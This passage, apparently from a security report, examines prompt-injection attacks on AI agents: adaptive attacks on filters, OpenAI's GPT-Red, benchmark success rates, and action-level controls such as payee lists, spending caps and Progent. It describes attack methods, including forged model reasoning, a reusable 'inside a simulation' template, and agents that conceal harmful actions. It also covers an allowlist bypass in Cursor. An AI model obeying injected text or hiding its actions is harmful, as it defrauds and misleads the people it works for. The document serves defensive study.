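More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, but the failure rates are hard to interpret because, as Nasr and colleagues warn, participants' skill and effort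 varied. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it, and this variation is a more likely explanation than the filter helping the attackers.

The researchers deliberately made the test severe. They assumed a well-resourced attacker and, in the automated attacks on filters, supplied the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a fraudster emailing invoices would not get. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, and did not test designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted content. The attack would have been certain to fail against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

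### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues concluded from earlier research on image recognition that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks gives little lasting protection. Training works better when it keeps generating new attacks against the current version of the model, but only against the kinds of attack it generates.

OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* acknowledged that earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that did not work. By 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), common robustness tests also gave little guidance on what to improve, because the company's latest models already scored near the top of them.

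*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learns by self-play alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker sends an injection, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI explains in The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and complete their original tasks. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks. OpenAI used computing power comparable to some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and called this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

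OpenAI then uses the resulting attacks to train the models it releases. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attack that forges the model's own reasoning, much like those in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and, after training, less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after practising in simulation. GPT-Red reduced the price of an item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

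Training a model on GPT-Red's attacks is the most promising of the training methods, but it has the limit that Nasr and colleagues identified. A person or a different program may try attacks that GPT-Red did not find. About 3.8% of the "stronger" injections in OpenAI's tests also still worked after the training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Outsiders cannot use GPT-Red to check the results, since OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent misuse.

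### AutoDojo and attackers with small budgets

Few criminals are likely to run hundreds of queries with access to a filter's scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic attacker that needs fewer resources. This attacker does not know which defence the agent uses and learns only whether each injection succeeded, as a fraudster would by checking whether money had arrived in an account. It still needs repeated opportunities to plant text that the agent will read.

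AutoDojo starts with injections from earlier research and ranks them by success rate. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the ranking to infer the likely type of defence and writes a new injection. The benchmark tries it on several user requests and adds the result to the ranking. The process runs for only six rounds per target.

The researchers tested ten defences:

- Prompting defences: spotlighting and a simple reminder of the user's request.
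- Filters: PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter.
- System-level designs: Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict the agent's tool calls or control how untrusted data can affect them.

On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every instance of AgentDojo's fixed attack, but AutoDojo's injections got past it 28.0% of the time. Switching from the fixed attack to AutoDojo also raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. The results depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack just 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so every defence tested on it appeared to work.

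The system-level designs held up better. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT. The rate against DRIFT was more than double that of the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues point out that DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and an attacker can try to fool that model. ROPE and CaMeL track where data came from, so rewording an injection does not bypass them if their rules are correct. Progent also held up in a small test by Narisetty and colleagues with another model, where it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% and a hand-written adaptive attack did not raise it.

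These designs also prevented some legitimate work. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL caused the largest reduction of any defence on four of the five models, although Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most 7 points. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so outside confirmation of AutoDojo's results would be useful. Two of them had also worked on PIGuard, which performed badly.

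How precisely the user states the request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted the benchmark's requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user supplies.
- A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves details to a document, such as paying the bill in a named file.
- An action-open request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

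Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two categories. This difference persisted with filters once the attacker adapted. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time for action-open requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones. When the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says, the attacker can write the malicious action as an ordinary item in the document, leaving nothing for the filter to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in every category, partly because Progent and DRIFT often allowed only read-only tools for open-ended requests.

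The purchasing assistant's standing task is parameter-open because the assistant is told to pay but takes the account number from the invoice. The company could make the task more precise by having the assistant take account numbers from the company's own supplier records.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Both studies found that filters also interfered with legitimate work. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks in Nasr and colleagues' test, down from 74%. In AutoDojo, the same two filters cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model. Better filters would interfere less, but when attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate filter are false.

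Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 documents, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are harmless. The filter catches 99 of the malicious documents and misses one. It also flags 999 harmless ones, or about ten for each real attack. The probability that a flagged document is malicious follows from Bayes' rule:

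P(malicious | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

So 91% of the alarms are false, even though the filter correctly classifies 99% of malicious documents and 99% of harmless ones. At 200 invoices and emails a day, the purchasing company would get about two false alarms a day and catch one real attack about every five days. If the software blocks flagged invoices automatically, genuine suppliers go unpaid. If employees check them, they spend most of that time on harmless documents.

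The ratio of false alarms to real ones depends heavily on how common attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million, and at that rate the same filter would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for each real one. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack, the company's filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless documents before false alarms outnumbered real ones.

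The 99% detection rate also probably comes from a test with known attacks. If an adaptive attacker reduced it to 50%, half the attacks would get through, and the filter would raise about twenty false alarms for each attack it caught. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless invoices.

### What model-level defences still achieve

Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Such attacks are common, and most of the injections researchers have found on live websites were crude. A filter or a well-trained model that stops them prevents losses, particularly when an attacker reuses the same wording against many companies. Narisetty and colleagues also consider these defences useful as one layer among several.

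Defences also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. In the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 58 to 110 with MELON. Each failed attempt against a live company is another suspicious email that someone might notice. But an attacker who can rent the same model and set up a similar defence may be able to rehearse in private, and 110 automated queries would cost little compared with the value of one large invoice.

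## What an attack success rate means over many attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another, so an attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is stated. Developers publish two kinds of rate. The per-attempt rate is the share of single attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

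Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Real attacks rarely meet these two conditions, and the formula can be a long way out.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

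A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built ART from attacks in a public contest, keeping those that worked on several models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

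The card has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder does not specify which chart its figures come from. The figures are therefore better evidence of how attack success rises with repeated attempts than of how well Opus 4.5 resists hidden text in an invoice.

The formula overshoots because 4.7% is an average over scenarios, and some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If scenario i has its own per-attempt rate p_i, the correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario and then takes the average:

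rate within k attempts = average over all i of [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ]

The result is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average rate. Further attempts add nothing in a scenario the attacker has already broken, and very little in one that almost never breaks.

An invented example comes close to the measured figures. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios, and never succeeds in the rest. The average per-attempt rate is then 4.7%, and the attacker breaks 34% of the scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that a 63% success rate can mean an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to break each vulnerable scenario and will never break the others.

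Later tests show this clustering directly. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 14 tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Shade made 200 attempts at each task, and 0.54% of them succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. If all the tasks had shared that rate, Shade should have succeeded at least once on about nine of them. Instead, all of its roughly 15 successes came from one task, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

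Attempts within a scenario are also correlated, because the outcome depends heavily on wording, which attackers reuse. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had worked in a competition. At least half worked again on the Claude models, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts on those models had succeeded in the competition. An attacker therefore has good reason to resend an email that has worked, but gains less than the formula suggests by resending a failed one with small changes.

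The formula may instead give too low a figure if an attacker uses each failure to write a better email, because p then rises with every attempt.

### The Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark

Anthropic stopped reporting ART in 2026 because its recent models scored close to the maximum. It now reports results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which OpenAI also uses. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper that describes it, so these companies helped create a benchmark that ranks their own models.

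The attacks come from competitions. In the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The agent used tools such as email or shopping systems in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker had to get the agent to take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

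In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer gave no sign of the attack. Each score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

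The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts as successful only if the model also conceals the action in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of these, so its attack success rate was 8.5%. A company whose assistant pays a fraudster has lost the money even if the assistant mentions the payment afterwards.

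That 8.5% was the highest rate in the competition, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Participants still successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. A fraudster who emails invoices to a company knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the same competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

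The competition rates count every failed attempt, including those by beginners. For the benchmark, Gray Swan keeps only attacks that have worked. The first version used up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. Against Opus 4.5, 2.5% of them succeeded, five times the model's rate in the competition. Newer versions draw on competitions held in 2026 and favour attacks that worked on several models. In these versions, 15 attempts means 15 tries with attacks from a fixed collection. Nobody revises the attacks for the model being tested, so the benchmark does not measure resistance to an adaptive attack.

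### Results for the models of 2026

The table gives results from three system cards, in per cent. The attack sets differ, so comparisons between models are fair only within one set. A dash marks a value that the card gives only in a chart.

| Attack set and source | Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
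| | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9 |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| First and second quarters: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2 |
| First and second quarters: 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5 |
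| | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0 |

OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's set of attacks is smaller than Anthropic's, but the two probably overlap heavily because both draw on the same competitions.

Both developers' newer models are clearly harder to hijack. On OpenAI's set, GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In both of Anthropic's comparisons, the Claude models had much lower rates than other developers' models, most of which had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts on the larger set.

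The absolute rates are much less stable than the ranking. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the smaller set and 4.8% on the larger one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The 2% figure for Opus 5 therefore reflects the attacks used as much as the model.

Test conditions also varied. Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Other safety classifiers were running, though, and they sent 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to the older Opus 4.8. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include further safeguards. OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards on.

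Models that developers entered in the competitions are at a disadvantage because participants wrote attacks specifically for them, so Anthropic left them out of the larger comparison. Shade has a similar problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade on a different set of 85 recorded tasks, advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models.

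The lowest rates are based on very few successful attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 worked five times in 7,124 runs, so five more successes would have doubled its per-attempt rate. The success rate within 15 attempts also varied, from 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen to 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The purchasing company should therefore look at the figure for the way its own assistant works. If the assistant pays by clicking through the bank's website, 4.1% is a better guide than the overall 1.0%.

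### From a rate to the purchasing assistant's exposure

Suppose that 50 fraudsters target the purchasing assistant over some period and that each runs a campaign of up to 15 emails. If each campaign has a 2.0% chance of success, as for Opus 5 on the smaller attack set, and the campaigns are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

Over many campaigns, a rate that seems negligible for one gives a 64% chance of at least one fraudulent payment. The chance is 91% at the same model's 4.8% rate on the larger set, and about 40% at Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate.

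The result depends on how many times each fraudster tries. If the 50 fraudsters sent only one email each, Opus 5's per-attempt rate of 0.2% would apply, and the chance of at least one success would be about 10%. The 200 genuine emails and invoices that arrive each day do not affect the result, because the rate applies only to attacks. The company would need an estimate of how many attacks it receives, and it probably doesn't have a good one.

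The 64% is an illustration, not a forecast. Gray Swan selected the benchmark's attacks for their strength, and the attackers who wrote them knew details of the target that an outsider would have to guess. An ordinary fraudster's emails would probably succeed less often.

Other differences make the real risk higher. A determined attacker can adapt and send more than 15 emails. The benchmark's rates are also averages over many scenarios, while the company runs only one. If its assistant resembled the single task that Shade broke on Opus 5, where each attempt had a 7.5% chance, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. If it resembled one of the other 13 tasks, even 200 attempts might all fail. The company can't tell from the published average which case is closer to its own.

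The campaigns may not be independent either. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template worked, with only minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Fraudsters who share such a template would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all 50 campaigns would have the same outcome, so the chance of at least one success would be only 2%, but the company would lose 50 payments if they succeeded. Correlation leaves the expected number of successful campaigns at one (50 × 0.02), but makes a loss less likely and much larger when it happens.

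None of these rates measures the size of a loss. The benchmark counts each successful attack once, whether the agent hid an email or transferred money. If a hijacked purchasing assistant can pay out at most $500, a campaign with a 2.0% chance of success has an expected loss of at most $10. If it can pay out $500,000, the expected loss could be as high as $10,000, with the same model and attack success rate. A better model would make a successful attack less likely, but one that succeeded could still take the $500,000. Willison thinks training has made injection much harder, after a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

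## Limiting what the agent is able to do

To limit the damage a successful attack can do, the purchasing company has to bound the assistant's actions with action-level controls. These are fixed rules, written in ordinary code outside the model, that allow or refuse each tool call. An action is bounded when these controls cap its worst possible effect, whatever an attacker gets the model to do.

Designers can start from the worst case that David C tells them to assume, in which an attacker has direct access to the tools. If the payment tool accepts any amount and any account number, the attacker could empty the company's bank account. With an unrestricted email tool, the attacker could send the company's order records to anyone or write to suppliers in the company's name.

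OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the unrestricted payment tool, this is the loss of the whole balance, regardless of the attack success rate. Each control should reduce the maximum completed effect, and a control that leaves it unchanged does not limit how much harm the agent can do.

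### The reference monitor

The code that enforces the limits sits between the model and its tools. Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues use the three requirements for a reference monitor as a checklist for agent defences.

The system must invoke the monitor for every action. If the purchasing assistant can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, it can bypass the limits in its payment tool. EchoLeak exploited this kind of gap, because the image that carried the data out loaded without a tool call.

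The monitor must also be tamperproof. Suppose the register of approved suppliers is a spreadsheet that the assistant can edit. An attacker could then have the assistant add an account and pay it, and the monitor would allow the payment.

The monitor must be small enough for someone to verify. Code that compares an account number with a list takes a few lines, and a programmer can test every branch of it. Nobody can do the same for a second language model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious. The technical publisher O'Reilly also objects, in an article on agent security, that a second model can be fooled in the same way as the first.

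Two other principles from the same period determine what the rules should allow. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Denial by default means refusing any call that no rule allows. For example, a list of approved accounts blocks any new account a fraudster opens, which a list of known fraudulent accounts would let through. Denial by default also helps when software changes. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may add a write function to a connector that could previously only read data, and recommends keeping the function unavailable until someone has reviewed it.

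Such rules need exact values to check. In a tool call the amount is a separate parameter, so code can compare it with a limit. If the agent instead wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another model would have to interpret the sentence. O'Reilly accepts that a model may have to extract an amount from an email, but the code should then check that amount against the company's own records as well as the limit. In the article's example, a procurement agent has a ceiling of $50,000 per invoice and proposes a payment of $1.2 million. The code rejects the call before it reaches the payment service, and notifies a person.

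### Choosing the limits

The simplest limit is to not give the agent a tool, and the next simplest is to replace a general tool with a narrow one. Instead of a payment tool that takes an account number and an amount, the purchasing company could provide one that takes only an order number. The payment service would look up the supplier, the account and the amount due in the company's records. A false account number on an invoice would have no effect, even if the assistant treated it as genuine, because the tool has no parameter for it.

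Lists of permitted recipients and payees limit where money and messages can go, but only if outsiders cannot use the listed destinations. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases where outsiders could. One agent could contact only approved web domains, but these included a service where anyone could open an account, so an attacker could direct the agent to upload files to the attacker's account. Another company's list still contained an expired domain. Researchers registered it again, for about five dollars according to O'Reilly, and received customer data. In both cases, the software enforced the list correctly. Payee lists are easier to get right, because a bank account normally belongs to one customer while a web domain may serve millions.

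A deceived assistant can make repeated payments that each stay under a per-payment cap, so the company also needs a cap on the total over a period. That total has to include payments by every agent that can draw on the account. Similar caps can limit the rate of emails and deletions.

A company can block outbound channels to stop data theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected text can still enter the conversation and distort an answer. Willison approves of the design because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. However, he infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief.

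Listing every way an agent can send data out is hard. Willison describes a web-reading tool that could open only addresses that came from the user, search results or pages it had already opened. A researcher showed that the order in which an agent followed permitted links could spell out the user's name. The developer has since stopped the tool from following links it finds on pages.

Agents that write and run programs need a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks and other programs. A monitor can allow or block code before the agent runs it, but, as O'Reilly points out, it does not control what the code does once it is running. The purchasing company could sandbox the software that opens attachments and keep the bank credentials outside the sandbox.

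The agent's credentials need limits of their own. An attacker who steals a password that works for years can bypass the agent and its monitor. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly, work only for one task and one service, and stay out of the model's context window. It also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment cap at the bank still applies if someone steals the credential, while a cap in the agent's software does not.

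### A loss cap for the purchasing assistant

Suppose the company allows the assistant to pay only registered suppliers, with at most €5,000 in one payment and €20,000 in any 24 hours. It checks its accounts often enough to discover a misdirected payment and cut off the assistant within two days. The most it can misdirect in that time is:

€20,000 per day × 2 days = €40,000

The €40,000 cap on losses does not depend on the model or on the number and wording of the injections. For a campaign with a 2.0% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is at most €800. However, the cap applies to a single incident, so a second takeover next month could cost another €40,000.

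Invoices above the limit of €5,000 per payment go to an employee. The limit is not part of the calculation, but it means that an attacker needs at least eight payments to reach the maximum, so the company has more chances to notice the attack.

The money can go only to known suppliers, so an outside fraudster gains nothing from a successful injection. A dishonest supplier or a criminal who controls a supplier's bank account could still gain. The company knows whom it paid and can deduct the sum from later invoices, unless the supplier has gone out of business.

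The calculation depends on how the cap is enforced and how long the takeover lasts. If the cap restarts at midnight, a takeover from Monday evening to Wednesday evening spans three calendar days and can cost €60,000. The payment service must also reserve each sum before releasing the money, or two simultaneous payments could both fit under the same remaining allowance. The two days end only when the assistant can no longer pay, and stopping it may not be enough. OpenAI warns that a credential already held by another service may remain valid after an agent is stopped. If the company took a week to discover the problem, the maximum would rise to €140,000.

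The other tools need limits too. The company could arrange them as follows:

| Tool | Worst case without limits | Limit | Worst case that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A stranger receives the whole balance | Registered suppliers, €5,000 per payment, €20,000 in any 24 hours | Known suppliers receive €40,000 they should not have |
| Order lookup | The assistant can read every supplier's prices | Only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is processing, with a fresh context window for each supplier | The assistant misreads or misuses that supplier's records |
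| Email | Anyone can receive confidential records | Only the supplier concerned, with fixed wording that software fills in | The supplier receives a wrong or unnecessary notice |

An agent can still cause harm while staying within all these limits. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. The payment service would prevent this if it required every payment to match an open order. Limits also cannot ensure that the assistant does its job. An injection could cause it to skip a competitor's invoices, or to use up the day's €20,000 so that genuine suppliers have to wait.

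### Rules for combining powers

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. EchoLeak and similar data thefts relied on a combination described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The purchasing assistant has all three, since it reads order records, opens strangers' invoices and sends email.

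Willison is particularly concerned about users who combine tools from different makers into one agent, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. Each maker can secure its own tool, but nobody has checked the combination. A single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supplied all three capabilities, since it could read messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes. When researchers reported such flaws, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, which Willison considers the easiest capability to remove without making an agent much less useful.

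The trifecta describes data theft, so it misses an agent that pays a fraudster or deletes files without sending any private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. It says that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
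- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Here, a session is the work done within one context window, and changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session, Meta requires approval from a person or another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's email. To remove untrusted input (A), it could read only messages from trustworthy senders. To remove access to sensitive data (B), it could work in a test environment that has none. To restrict external communication (C), it could send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web with no access to internal data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate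 externally before opening internal files.

The purchasing assistant might satisfy the rule by paying and writing only to registered suppliers, by analogy with the trusted recipients. But the rule doesn't limit amounts. A €1 payment and a €1 million payment both change state, so a company that follows the rule still needs to cap payments.

The rule also has a gap. After first praising it, Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that strangers can influence and that can change things can do damage even without private data, such as by deleting public web pages or sending thousands of abusive messages. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

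The other two pairs can also fail. An agent restricted to trusted senders is exposed if a criminal breaks into one of their mailboxes, or if the agent reads notes it saved after opening a stranger's document in an earlier session. An assistant that only recommends payments cannot change state, but a false recommendation can lead an employee to pay. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answers as a less serious outcome outside the rule's scope, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

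A third rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it for its simplicity. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask about its progress, but may not order the company's bank to pay. The purchasing assistant could therefore record the invoice after reading it, but another component would have to make the payment. Narisetty and colleagues describe an older version of the idea in Biba's integrity model, in which a program that reads less trusted data can no longer alter more trusted data.

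This rule handles the combination of A and C better than Meta's, because a stranger has no right to delete the company's web pages. It works less well when the company misjudges who wrote something, as when an employee with wide privileges forwards an email that contains an attacker's text. If the assistant reads several suppliers' emails in one session, it should keep only the privileges that all those suppliers share. It could still tell one supplier what another had written, because each is entitled to receive email from the company. Provenance labels, covered in the next section, let software track such differences for each piece of data.

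### Progent's rules for each tool call

Access rules written for an assistant's whole job are often too loose for a particular task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that creates rules for each user request and checks every tool call against them. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool when its parameters meet certain conditions. A rule for the purchasing assistant might allow payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers on a list. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an error message so that the agent can try another way to complete the user's task.

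Conditions in these rules refer only to the parameters of the call being checked, so a daily total needs a separate counter, for example in the payment service.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted content. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, which requires more tools. The model that writes the rules proposes adding these tools to them.

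Progent treats the proposal according to whether it gives the agent more power. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed replacement, the change is a narrowing when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent treats a rule change as a narrowing if every call that the new rules allow was already allowed. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this for each tool. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, such as limiting Slack messages to the user's own account. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. If an injected email leads the model to propose allowing a tool that forwards the whole inbox, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

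Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because these are outside Progent's scope.

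In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. This makes the low attack success rates more impressive, but it also means that the mathematical guarantee against unapproved expansion did not contribute to them. They depended on how well a language model wrote the rules, which is a model-level defence by the definition used here. With the initial rules fixed and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a reviewer, assumed to be security-conscious, checked the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to check.

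Three kinds of adaptive attack, including injected instructions for the model to loosen the rules, raised the attack success rate only slightly. The outside tests described earlier, in AutoDojo and by Narisetty and colleagues, were somewhat less favourable.

An attack can also succeed without breaking any rule. On ASB, most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

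As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes, Progent checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about false statements in an agent's answers. It also doesn't yet work for agents that operate a screen, because a click at a certain position doesn't reveal the payee or the amount. A company that wants such rules should connect its assistant to the bank through a structured payment tool.

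### When the limits themselves fail

Action-level controls are software and can have bugs. Two official records describe flaws in coding agents that let an agent exceed its limits.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could let the agent automatically run commands on an approved list. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-22708, some commands built into the command line could run without being on the list and without the user's approval. An attacker could use prompt injection to run these commands and change settings that affect how approved commands behave. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

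Cursor's monitor failed the first requirement because some commands never reached the check. The list also approved commands by name, even though settings elsewhere can change what a command does. A tool that accepts only an order number is much less prone to this kind of mistake than one that accepts any command.

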